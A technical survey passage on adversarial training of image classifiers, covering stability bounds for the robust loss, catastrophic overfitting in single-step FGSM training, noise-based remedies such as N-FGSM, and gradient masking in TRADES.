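All of this requires a smooth loss, and taking a maximum over perturbations can make a smooth loss non-smooth. One example is a model with a single weight $\theta$ that predicts $\theta x$ and is trained with squared error. Its only training example is $x=1$, $y=1$, and the attacker may change $x$ by up to 0.25. The clean loss $(\theta-1)^2$ is smooth.

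If $\theta$ is slightly below 1, the prediction is too low, and the attacker makes it worse by lowering $x$ to 0.75. If $\theta$ is slightly above 1, the worst change is to raise $x$ to 1.25. Near $\theta=1$ the robust loss is therefore

$$h(\theta)=\begin{cases}(1-0.75\,\theta)^2 & \theta\le 1\\(1.25\,\theta-1)^2 & \theta\ge 1.\end{cases}$$

The two pieces meet at $\theta=1$, but the slope jumps there from −0.375 to 0.625, because the worst perturbation switches sides.

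Suppose two runs are at 0.99 and 1.01, with a learning rate of 0.1. If both take one step on the clean loss, the gap between them shrinks from 0.02 to 0.016. If they step on the robust loss instead, they cross, moving to 1.029 and 0.944, and the gap grows to 0.084, even though both runs use the same example and the loss is convex. Had they started only a ten-millionth apart, on opposite sides of the kink, the same step would still have left them about 0.1 apart.

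There is another kink at $\theta=0$, where the attack's best direction also flips. Kinks are much more common when there are many pixels and a separate limit on each, as in the usual CIFAR-10 attack. For linear regression with such limits, the robust loss contains the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, which has a kink wherever any weight crosses zero.

### How the extra distance accumulates

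In one dimension the damage is limited. The next step brings the two runs back to 0.031 apart. In many dimensions, each step can push them apart in a new direction. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how far this can go. Convexity ensures that the difference between the two gradients never pushes the runs directly apart, so a shared step gives

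$$d_{t+1}^2\le d_t^2+\alpha^2\big\|\nabla h(\theta)-\nabla h(\theta')\big\|^2\le d_t^2+4\alpha^2G^2 .$$

After $T$ shared steps, the distance is at most $2\alpha G\sqrt{T}$. The replaced example adds another term, which brings the bound to order $\alpha G(\sqrt{T}+T/n)$. Bassily and colleagues also constructed a loss where every step is perpendicular to the current position and the distance grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

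Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, applied this to the robust loss. Their upper bound carries over directly. For the lower bound, they constructed a smooth, convex clean loss whose robust version has the harmful kinks. Replacing one example then moves the final weights by at least the order of

$$\min\{1,\,T/n\}\,\alpha\sqrt{T}+\alpha T/n ,$$

whereas ordinary training on a smooth convex loss has only the second term. The difference can be large. One hundred epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, in mini-batches of 128, take about 39,100 steps. That makes $\sqrt{T}$ about 198 and $T/n$ about 0.8. A smaller learning rate and more steps would restore a good guarantee, but the schedule that Xing and colleagues derive needs $T=n^2$, or 2.5 billion steps, and they call it impractical.

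The lower bound shows that some problem behaves this badly. It does not show that image classification is such a problem.

### Noise as a way around the kinks

Xing and colleagues propose to make training avoid the kinks by adding noise. Each step of their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the weights and to the image.
2. Attack the noisy image, using the noisy weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the noisy weights.
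4. Apply that gradient to the original weights, and pull them back if they leave a ball of fixed radius.

In the one-weight example, suppose both runs add the same noise to $\theta$, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The kink then lies between the two noisy weights only 8% of the time. Otherwise both noisy weights are on the same side of the kink, so their gradients are nearly equal and the step moves the two runs closer together.

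In the general proof, let $p$ be the probability that the noisy weights and image land within a small distance $\zeta$ of a kink. Elsewhere the gradient changes at a rate of at most $B/\zeta$ for some constant $B$. If the learning rate is below $\zeta/B$, the $\sqrt{T}$ term shrinks to roughly $\sqrt{p}+1/\sqrt{n}$ times its size without noise. Noise does not reduce the error from an imprecise attack, which adds a term that grows with every step.

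The theorem covers linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss, with Gaussian inputs. It is weaker than uniform stability because it holds for most datasets drawn from such a model, not for every possible dataset. The lower bound for training without noise uses a different, purpose-built loss, so the two results don't prove that noise helps on any one problem.

Xing and colleagues simulated linear regression with ten weights and estimated how fast the gradient changed from step to step. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 reduced the average rate by only 6%, from 178.9 to 167.7, but it reduced the 99.9th percentile from 323 to 234. This pattern would be expected if training rarely meets a kink and noise makes it rarer still, so the simulation supports the mechanism beyond what the theorems alone could show.

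Noise may also help where there are no kinks. *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (2025) includes a theorem that, for ordinary training on smooth losses, averaging the loss over random changes to the weights gives a smaller stability bound after enough steps. Wider noise lowers the bound further. So a benefit from noise in a real network would not confirm that kinks were the problem.

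Xing and colleagues also trained deep networks on CIFAR-10, five times per setting. They treat random crops and flips as noise on the data, and they add noise to the weights at a learned scale. The table gives the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, in percentage points, with its standard deviation over the five runs. An L2 budget limits the overall length of the change to an image, not the change to each pixel.

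| Training | No noise | Crops and flips | Crops, flips and weight noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, L2 budget 0.5 | 41.7 ± 0.34 | 19.8 ± 1.30 | 14.6 ± 1.41 |
| Standard, 8/255 per pixel | 38.5 ± 0.25 | 14.3 ± 0.51 | 10.3 ± 1.25 |
| TRADES, L2 budget 0.5 | 39.9 ± 0.78 | 10.6 ± 0.78 | 4.4 ± 0.46 |

Both kinds of noise reduce the gap between training and test accuracy every time, but part of the reduction comes from lower training accuracy. In the 8/255 setting, weight noise narrows the gap by 4.0 points because training accuracy falls by 2.5 points and test accuracy rises by 1.5.

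The standard deviations don't change in step with the gaps. Under standard training they rise each time Xing and colleagues add noise, while under TRADES weight noise lowers them. Only one of the six changes passes the variance-ratio test, whose threshold for five runs is about 6.4. That change, adding crops and flips under the L2 budget, halves the gap and multiplies its variance by 14. One pass in six comparisons is weak evidence that noise increases the spread, but the table also gives no general support for the claim that noise reduces it. These figures describe the spread of the gap, which can differ from the spread of the test accuracy.

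### A bound that depends on the budget

Xing and colleagues' upper bound does not contain the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. It is the same for an attack too weak to matter as for a strong one, as Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, pointed out. They replaced smoothness with a looser condition:

$$\|\nabla h(\theta_1)-\nabla h(\theta_2)\|\le\beta\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+\eta,\qquad \eta=2L_z\epsilon .$$

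Here $L_z$ limits how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes as the image changes. The worst perturbations for two sets of weights can be at most $2\epsilon$ apart, so the gradient can jump by at most $2L_z\epsilon$. In the one-weight example, the gradient changes by 2 per unit of $x$ on average across the attacker's range, so $\eta=2\times2\times0.25=1$, which equals the jump in slope from −0.375 to 0.625.

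Every shared step now adds up to $\alpha\eta$ to the distance, even for a convex loss. The gap between training and test loss is then at most

$$G\Big(\eta+\frac{2G}{n}\Big)\alpha T ,$$

which reduces to Hardt and colleagues' result when $\epsilon=0$. Xiao and colleagues use it to explain robust overfitting, the fall in test robustness late in training. The error from incomplete optimisation falls as training goes on, while the term $G\eta\alpha T$ keeps growing, so at some point further training does more harm than good. More data does not reduce that term.

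In their experiments with a constant learning rate, robust test accuracy did fall faster at larger budgets. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also finds that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is severe at larger budgets and mild at 2/255. However, it offers a different explanation, based on features that several classes share, so the pattern alone doesn't establish that the stability account is correct.

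For a convex loss, both bounds hold. The new one grows like $\eta T$ and the older one like $2G\sqrt{T}$, so at 39,100 steps the new one is tighter only if $\eta$ is less than about 1% of $G$. This may explain why Xiao and colleagues saw test accuracy fall almost in proportion to $T$ at small budgets but more like $\sqrt{T}$ at large ones, which they left as an open question. The smaller of the two bounds has this shape, although a real network need not follow an upper bound.

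Later work has mostly extended the same idea. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) derives a similar bound for networks of computers that train together, again for convex losses. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Xiao and colleagues' non-convex bound to the cross-entropy loss that classifiers normally use. Its version of $\eta$ includes a constant that remains when the budget is zero, so it loses the property that motivated the approach. The paper's benchmark of 229 networks is more informative. In it, adversarial training had a larger gap between training and test performance than training on random perturbations, which involves no worst-case search.

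*Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) computes the path of gradient descent exactly for simple models with many dimensions. Its "stability threshold" is the learning rate below which the weights move steadily towards the solution, and one of the threshold's three terms comes from the adversarial perturbation. Stability here is a property of a single run, not a comparison between datasets.

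### From theorems to deep networks

Deep networks violate most of the assumptions. Their losses are not convex, and *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) notes that the common ReLU activation does not strictly satisfy the smoothness condition even without an attack. Xing and colleagues write that the link between stability tools and neural networks is still an open question. Their theorem for neural networks covers two-layer networks that are wide enough to behave almost like linear models.

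The bounds can also be too loose to be useful in practice. With $G=1$, a learning rate of 0.1 and 39,100 steps, the term for ordinary training in Xiao and colleagues' convex bound is about 0.16. The adversarial term is 39 even with $\eta$ as small as 0.01, whereas a ten-class network that gives every class equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3. Hardt and colleagues also found their own bounds pessimistic. When they trained pairs of networks with the same seed on datasets that differed in one example, the distance between the weights grew more slowly than linearly, although the theory allowed exponential growth.

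The theory is pessimistic partly because it defines stability by the worst pair of datasets. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that this definition ignores the distribution of the data. Experiments can't simply make up for this, because no test can certify an algorithm's stability from limited data, according to proofs cited in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (Barber and Samworth, 2026).

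### From datasets to seeds

Even a tight bound would say little about the spread across seeds, since uniform stability compares only averages over seeds.

The proofs follow individual runs but assume that both runs use the same random choices. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) calls this coupled randomness. Two runs with different seeds on the same dataset start from different weights and train on different examples at nearly every step, and each such step can add $2\alpha G$ to the distance between them. The resulting bound is about $n$ times as large as the bound for replacing one example in ordinary convex training, which is too large to be useful.

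Sharing the random choices matters most for the argument about noise. In the one-weight example, noise helped because both runs received the same draw. If each run draws its own noise, the noisy weights land on opposite sides of the kink about half the time, and the noise drives the runs apart. Noise could still reduce the spread in other ways, such as by leading every run to weights of similar quality, but the stability theorems don't show that it does.

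The growth recursion applies to two runs with the same seed that differ only in hardware rounding. They share the same data, data order and noise, and start with a tiny difference. A kink can make that difference large in a single step, as happened with the runs a ten-millionth apart. Rounding errors could therefore matter more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, though the theory doesn't establish that they do. Repeating both kinds of training with a fixed seed, without forcing deterministic operations, would test this directly.

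## Collapse in single-step training and random noise on the inputs

In single-step adversarial training, runs that differ only in their seed can end more than 30 points apart in robust accuracy. The cause is catastrophic overfitting, which can begin after many normal epochs and often takes less than one epoch. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named it in *Fast is better than free* and showed that adding noise to each image before the FGSM step can prevent it. Later methods use more noise, penalise curvature in the loss, or start the attack from a better point.

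### How the collapse unfolds

FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the loss keeps rising along the gradient direction up to the edge of the budget. Suppose the budget is 8 and the loss at distance $t$ in that direction is $0.2+0.1t$. One full step reaches the edge, where the loss is highest, at 1.0. Now suppose the loss is instead $0.2+0.1\,t(8-t)$. The gradient at the clean image still points outward, so FGSM still steps to $t=8$, but the loss there is 0.2, the same as at the clean image. The worst perturbation is at $t=4$, where the loss is 1.8. PGD with a step size of 2 reaches it in two steps.

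Such a bend can feed itself:

1. For a few images, the loss starts to curve within the budget.
2. FGSM oversteps the peak on those images and produces examples that are hardly more difficult than the clean ones.
3. The weight update lowers the loss at the end of the step. The objective does not involve the points in between, so the peak there can grow.
4. The same happens to more images, until training runs on what amounts to clean data. FGSM accuracy rises and PGD accuracy falls towards zero.

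There is evidence for both the start and end of this sequence. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before a collapse, the FGSM step lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that found a sharp peak in the loss along the FGSM direction in collapsed networks.

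Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights every few dozen batches. The gradients changed first. Over 200 to 300 batches, the cosine between the FGSM direction and the PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Robustness collapsed only after this, mostly within 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

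Overstepping can't fully explain the collapse, because small steps fail too. After the collapse, the network had a robust accuracy of 86% against PGD with three steps of 2/255, but ten-step PGD broke it. Gradient masking had made the gradients near each image misleading.

Pan also asked why training doesn't undo the damage. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about three quarters of the robustness. Because the loss differs so little, almost nothing pushes gradient descent to go back. This is a better explanation of why the collapse lasts than of why it starts. Part of the argument also assumes that the weights drift in no preferred direction, but Pan says this does not hold for plain FGSM, the method used for these measurements.

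*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern. The comparison is plausible because FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the network may be able to infer the label from the perturbation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that a collapsing network loses almost all the features that several classes share, though this loss could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. These explanations are compatible with one another.

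### Why some seeds collapse and others survive

The loss can curve more within a larger budget. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) describes an experiment in which plain FGSM collapsed at budgets above 6/255, and FGSM with a random start collapsed at budgets above 9/255. Well above the threshold, the seed hardly matters. Pan's three runs of plain FGSM at 8/255 all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 of 100.

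Near the threshold it matters a great deal. De Jorge and colleagues trained each method with three seeds and tested it using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. Plain FGSM on CIFAR-100 scored 39.70 ± 0.16 at a budget of 4/255 and 0.00 ± 0.00 at 8/255. At 6/255 it scored 10.93 ± 14.64. They do not list the individual runs, but as with ELLE's failed run, the mean and standard deviation nearly determine them:

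| Training method | Setting | Reported | Three scores that fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | CIFAR-100, 6/255 | 10.93 ± 14.64 | 31.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| FreeAT | CIFAR-10, 12/255 | 22.99 ± 16.26 | 34.5, 34.5, 0 |
| PGD with two steps | CIFAR-10, 14/255 | 22.89 ± 15.26 | 33.7, 33.7, 1.3 |
| MultiGrad (gradients at three random points) | CIFAR-10, 14/255 | 9.55 ± 13.50 | 28.6, 0, 0 |

The reconstruction assumes that the standard deviations were computed with a divisor of $n$ and that runs with the same outcome have similar scores. Under these assumptions, the failed runs of FreeAT and MultiGrad score exactly zero, which supports the first assumption. Two-step PGD training also collapses, but only at a larger budget.

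A simple model shows why mixed results occur only in a narrow range of budgets. If a run has probability $h$ of collapsing in each epoch, a fraction $(1-h)^{30}$ of runs survive 30 epochs. That is 97% for $h=0.1\%$, 50% for $h=2.3\%$ and 0.1% for $h=20\%$. If $h$ rises steeply with the budget, three seeds will nearly always agree except in a narrow band of intermediate budgets. The real probability changes during training, as the close timing of Pan's three collapses suggests. A run that survives might also have collapsed with more training. In one comparison by de Jorge and colleagues, FGSM with a random start had not collapsed at epoch 22 but had by epoch 24.

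Runs can also recover from collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that FGSM with a random start occasionally collapsed even at its recommended settings, but regained its robustness within a few batches. Recovery became less likely late in training, when the learning rate was small. Switching to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began also rescued training without the random start. The final score of a run near the threshold therefore depends on when it collapses and whether it recovers before the learning rate gets too low.

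Small random differences seem to be enough to decide whether a run collapses. Pan built a single-step method with strong penalties on inconsistent outputs and trained it with four seeds. Two runs avoided collapse, with a mean accuracy of 50.67% under AutoAttack, and the other two ended at 7.57% and 7.48%. Adding measurements during training changed the sequence of random numbers, and different seeds then collapsed, so avoiding collapse is not a fixed property of a seed. The order in which images fail is more regular. Images that the network classified by a small margin tended to fail first, and the order in one run correlated with the order in another (0.48).

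### Random noise before the gradient step

FGSM with a random start, or FGSM-RS, perturbs each image by

$$\delta=\Pi_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\Big(\eta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{U}[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^d .$$

It draws uniform noise $\eta$ within the budget for each of the $d$ pixel values, computes the gradient at the noisy image, takes a step of $\alpha=1.25\,\epsilon$, and clips the total change to the budget.

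De Jorge and colleagues proposed N-FGSM, which draws the noise from a wider range and does not clip:

$$\delta=\eta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{U}[-k,k]^d .$$

By default, $k=2\epsilon$ and $\alpha=\epsilon$. The method treats the noise as data augmentation, like a random crop, so the attack starts from the noisy image and the total change may exceed the budget.

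Take a pixel with value 100, a budget of 8, and a gradient that says to raise it. Plain FGSM always gives 108. The other two depend on the draw:

| Method | Noise | After the step | After clipping | New value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM-RS (step 10) | +5 | +15 | +8 | 108 |
| FGSM-RS (step 10) | −6 | +4 | +4 | 104 |
| N-FGSM (step 8) | +12 | +20 | no clipping | 120 |
| N-FGSM (step 8) | −12 | −4 | no clipping | 96 |

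The third row shows why clipping works badly with wide noise. If N-FGSM clipped its result, +20 would become +8, but clipping the noise alone would also give +8, so the gradient step would contribute nothing. Averaged over all draws, clipping would cut the step's contribution from 8 to 4, making the training examples more like random noise. In the experiments at 8/255, clipping lowered robust accuracy, and the drop was larger with more noise.

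### What the noise does

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because it makes the perturbations more varied. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, while FGSM-RS can move each pixel by any amount up to that budget.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, proposed a different reason. They proved that the random step makes the average perturbation smaller, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. For a budget of 8, the root-mean-square change per pixel is 8 with FGSM and about 7.1 with FGSM-RS. Their account also fits the finding that FGSM-RS collapses when its step is too large.

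N-FGSM is a strong counterexample, since its root-mean-square change is about 12.2 and it collapses less, so the size of the change alone can't explain the benefit of noise. De Jorge and colleagues varied the noise and the step separately at 8/255. Without noise, training collapsed at every step size they tried. With noise, they found that a longer step needs more of it. At $0.5\epsilon$ of noise, a step of $\epsilon$ gave 47.9% robust accuracy and a step of $1.25\epsilon$ gave zero. Doubling the noise to $\epsilon$ raised accuracy at the $1.25\epsilon$ step to 49.7%, but a step of $1.5\epsilon$ still collapsed. The exact distribution of the noise seems unimportant, because Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave nearly the same results.

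Their preferred explanation is that wide noise smooths the loss. The loss around an image was close to linear after training with N-FGSM, but badly distorted after FGSM or FGSM-RS had collapsed. This fits the bent-loss example, because when every step starts from a different random point, a bend that makes the step from the clean image fail won't affect the step from most other points in the same way. However, the plots come from networks that had finished training, so we can't tell from them whether the smooth loss prevented collapse or just occurred in networks that didn't collapse.

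### N-FGSM across budgets

The main evidence for N-FGSM comes from 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 using a PreActResNet-18, with three seeds per perturbation budget. The scores are robust accuracies under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. GradAlign penalises gradients that point in different directions.

| Budget | FGSM | FGSM-RS | N-FGSM | GradAlign | Ten-step PGD training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
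| 4/255 | 67.11 ± 0.09 | 66.12 ± 0.22 | 67.09 ± 0.31 | 67.13 ± 0.26 | 68.29 ± 0.24 |
| 6/255 | 56.33 ± 0.41 | 54.87 ± 0.22 | 56.62 ± 0.26 | 56.27 ± 0.31 | 58.85 ± 0.18 |
| 8/255 | 0.00 | 46.08 ± 0.18 | 48.12 ± 0.07 | 48.14 ± 0.15 | 51.33 ± 0.31 |
| 10/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 41.56 ± 0.16 | 40.75 ± 0.28 | 45.02 ± 0.49 |
| 12/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 36.43 ± 0.16 | 34.51 ± 0.63 | 39.93 ± 0.50 |
| 16/255 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 27.67 ± 0.93 | 26.64 ± 0.27 | 32.22 ± 0.64 |

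Noise makes little difference where plain FGSM already works. At 4/255 and 6/255, N-FGSM and FGSM are level, and FGSM-RS is slightly worse than both. Noise helps by making larger budgets usable. Plain FGSM collapses somewhere between 6/255 and 8/255. FGSM-RS, which adds a random start within the budget, collapses between 8/255 and 10/255, and N-FGSM, which uses wider noise, does not collapse at any budget in the table.

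At each budget, three runs out of three without collapse would still be compatible with a true collapse rate of 63%. Pooling the 15 runs from 8/255 to 16/255, none of which collapsed, lowers the upper limit to 18%. The default settings were not always enough. De Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise to $4\epsilon$ at 16/255 on a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, and they used a shorter step for the larger budgets on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. FGSM-RS also began to collapse at a smaller budget on the WideResNet, where all three runs at 8/255 collapsed.

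Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent robust overfitting. On a longer schedule, N-FGSM's best checkpoint reached 48.48%, but its final network had only 36.56%.

### Penalties on curvature and informed starts

GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion's paper, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

The penalty compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point within the budget. In the bent-loss example, the slope is 0.8 at $t=0$ and −0.4 at $t=6$. Because these slopes have opposite signs, the penalty is at its maximum, while for the straight loss it is zero. The method uses the random point only to measure the loss surface, so the training image does not have to include the noise.

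The penalty's gradient requires second derivatives, so training takes about three times as much compute as FGSM. The weight $\lambda$ also needs tuning. On the longer schedule, de Jorge and colleagues had to raise it from 0.2 to 0.632 to stop the collapse. With a WideResNet on SVHN, they found no good value of $\lambda$ for perturbation sizes of 6/255 and above, and in some runs the model gave almost every image the same label.

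ELLE checks for curvature using losses instead of gradients. It picks two nearby points and a third on the line between them, and penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value a straight line would predict. In the example, the loss halfway between the two points is 1.8, and the straight line predicts 0.2.

FGSM-PGI begins each attack from perturbations saved earlier in training. A single step can then continue an earlier attack on the image, somewhat like a PGD attack spread over several epochs. According to Pan, the method also penalises the difference between the network's outputs at the starting point and at the finished adversarial example. This penalty makes it harder to tell what the saved perturbations contribute.

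Some methods change the step instead. *SORA* mentions one that sets each image's step size according to how similar the starting noise is to the gradient direction. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) presents adaptive $l^p$-FGSM, which adapts the step using gradient norms. This method prevented the collapse at 8/255 without any noise, so noise is not necessary at that budget.

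Penalising the warning sign may not prevent collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* proposes a penalty on examples whose loss falls after the attack step, and claims that it eliminates collapse. In the results Pan lists, N-AAER, a version of this method, is steady on CIFAR-10 (47.38 ± 0.18) but scores 8.74 ± 11.65 on Tiny-ImageNet. A standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that at least one run failed.

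### Sparse attacks, where a random start doesn't help

A sparse attack may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* tested single-step training against changes to 20 pixels. Single-step training reached 0.0% robust accuracy, compared with 36.2% for training with 20 attack steps. Starting from random noise did not prevent the collapse.

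The network was 77.5% accurate on clean images and 90.4% accurate on images with the full one-step perturbation, although a stronger sparse attack reduced its accuracy to zero. One would expect the one-step attack to raise accuracy if the network classifies images by the perturbation itself. Shrinking the perturbation never brought accuracy below 69.1%. When the attack limits the change to each pixel, the right perturbation may lie part of the way along the FGSM step. Here the step had changed the wrong pixels, so adjusting its length didn't help. The paper also found GradAlign and adaptive step sizes ineffective or insufficient.

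The paper also bounds how abruptly the gradient with respect to the weights can jump, much as Xiao and colleagues did. The bound grows with the distance between the worst perturbations for two sets of weights, and that distance can be much larger when the attacker may choose different pixels. The paper proposes smoothing the loss by replacing hard labels with soft ones and adding a TRADES-style penalty. Even without the soft labels, single-step training with the TRADES loss reached 31.0%, compared with 0.0% for ordinary single-step training, but this was still far below the 61.7% of the 20-step version.

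### The 2026 re-measurement

Pan and Yao reran these methods in their benchmark, training for 100 epochs, averaging the weights and choosing a checkpoint using held-out images. The table shows their AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 alongside the older ones from de Jorge and colleagues.

| Method | AutoAttack, 2022 | AutoAttack, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 37.28 ± 0.30 |
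| FGSM-RS | not reported | 43.09 ± 5.33 |
| N-FGSM | 44.36 ± 0.26 | 47.77 ± 0.41 |
| GradAlign | 44.11 ± 0.34 | 47.99 ± 0.62 |
| FGSM-PGI | not reported | 49.89 ± 0.08 |

The newer scores do not show whether a method avoided the collapse. Plain FGSM's score rose from zero to 37% because the benchmark kept averaged weights that were still robust. Pan found 11 CIFAR-10 runs in the benchmark's released records in which the unaveraged weights had collapsed. In seven of those runs, the averaged weights never collapsed.

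This may also explain why FGSM-RS scores vary so much across runs. In 2022, its three 30-epoch runs had similar scores under PGD (46.08 ± 0.18), but a 100-epoch run has more time to collapse. If one run collapses early, the benchmark keeps a less trained checkpoint from it, and that run's score ends up closer to plain FGSM's.

N-FGSM and GradAlign remain tied. They differ by 0.22 points, about half a standard error, so wide noise matches the gradient penalty without computing second derivatives. FGSM-PGI is 2.1 points ahead of N-FGSM, almost nine standard errors, which is too much to attribute to variation between seeds.

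FGSM-PGI also looks steadier than N-FGSM. Pooled over the benchmark's three datasets, N-FGSM's variance is 8.8 times as large, above the 4.3 threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level. This result is weaker than it looks, because FGSM-PGI is one of the steadiest of 21 methods, and N-FGSM is slightly steadier on Tiny-ImageNet.

The informed start is less clearly responsible. Adaptive $l^p$-FGSM with a noisy start and a consistency penalty reached 49.62%, close to FGSM-PGI. Pan's method also starts from fresh random noise and penalises inconsistent outputs. On CIFAR-100, after Pan had tuned the penalties, four seeds scored 27.20, 27.13, 27.13 and 27.13, higher than FGSM-PGI's 26.29 ± 0.16 and at least as consistent. But on CIFAR-10, with the penalties weighted differently, half of the same method's runs collapsed. A random start can therefore give very consistent results when the penalties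 suit the dataset. Isolating the effect of the start would require training FGSM-PGI with random noise in place of its saved perturbations and everything else unchanged, using enough seeds to count the collapses.

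## Overestimated robustness in some TRADES runs

A multi-step PGD attack usually exposes the collapse of single-step training, but it can miss a failure in TRADES. Li and colleagues found that TRADES sometimes produces a network whose accuracy under PGD is far higher than its accuracy under AutoAttack. They describe the problem as probabilistic, and one of their remedies is to retrain, which can help only if the problem doesn't occur in every run.

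A gap of a few points is normal because AutoAttack is the stronger attack. The published TRADES network for CIFAR-10 had its robust accuracy fall by 3.4 points when Croce and Hein retested it with AutoAttack. In failed runs, which Li and colleagues call unstable, the gap is disproportionately large.

### Settings that make failure more likely

Li and colleagues found that failures were more likely with smaller batches, larger learning rates, and lower values of $\beta$, the weight of the robustness term in the TRADES loss.

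Batch size and learning rate may work in the same way. The gradient from a mini-batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset. Halving the batch doubles the variance of that estimate, and with a larger learning rate, the same noise changes the weights more. If this is the explanation, the ordinary randomness of training promotes the failure. However, halving the batch also doubles the number of weight updates per epoch, so the association alone can't establish whether the noise or the number of updates matters.

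The last factor that Li and colleagues identify is the number of classes. Overestimation is more likely on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. But CIFAR-100 also has fewer training images per class (500 rather than 5,000), so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of classes.

A high failure rate would make some common safeguards unreliable. Suppose half of all runs at some setting are unstable, and someone trains three seeds and keeps the one with the highest accuracy under PGD. At least one of the three will be unstable 88% of the time. If masked gradients raise an unstable run's PGD accuracy above a stable run's, the person will usually keep an unstable one. Reporting a standard deviation doesn't necessarily help, because runs with masked gradients could all have similar PGD accuracy.

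### How training can defeat its own attack

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to gradient masking. A possible reason is that the attack and the robustness term in TRADES both act on the difference between the outputs on a clean image and on an altered image $x'$. The attack searches for an $x'$ that makes this difference large, and the robustness term penalises the difference at the $x'$ it finds. Training is meant to lower the penalty by making the outputs similar throughout the budget, but it can also do so by distorting the loss surface until the attack stops at an $x'$ that changes the outputs little.

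These outcomes can produce the same training loss. Suppose an image has an accuracy term of 0.5, $\beta=3$, and the attack finds a difference of 0.1. The loss is $0.5+3\times0.1=0.8$. If a difference of 2 exists elsewhere within the budget, the true worst-case loss is $0.5+3\times2=6.5$, but the weight update doesn't reflect that larger difference.

Penalties on a network's outputs have masked gradients before. Logit pairing is an older family of defences that penalise a network's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested three versions. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two clean images, logit squeezing penalises large logits, and adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of an image and its attacked version.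 The table gives accuracies on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a budget of 16/255.

| Training | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 400 larger steps, 100 restarts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| PGD training on half of each batch | 18.6% | 7.3% |

Logit squeezing scores highest under the short attack but near zero under the long one. Plots of its loss around an image showed a distorted surface on which a gradient attack can easily get stuck. This supports the idea that a penalty on outputs can mask gradients. The comparison with TRADES is imperfect because adversarial logit pairing, the version closest to TRADES, kept the most accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues think it may provide some real robustness, but they could not rule out that the distorted loss surface accounts for the gain.

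Their handwritten-digit results also suggest some caution about using AutoAttack's gradient-free Square Attack to identify failures. A network trained with logit squeezing kept 54.1% accuracy against SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points, but PGD with large steps and 10,000 restarts reduced its accuracy to 5.0%. Square Attack searches differently and may do better, but an attack that avoids backpropagation can still fail on a distorted loss surface.

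Replacing the TRADES attack with one that uses the correct label would test this explanation more directly. The attack would then no longer maximise the quantity that the robustness term penalises. If using the same quantity for both causes the masking, failures should become rarer.

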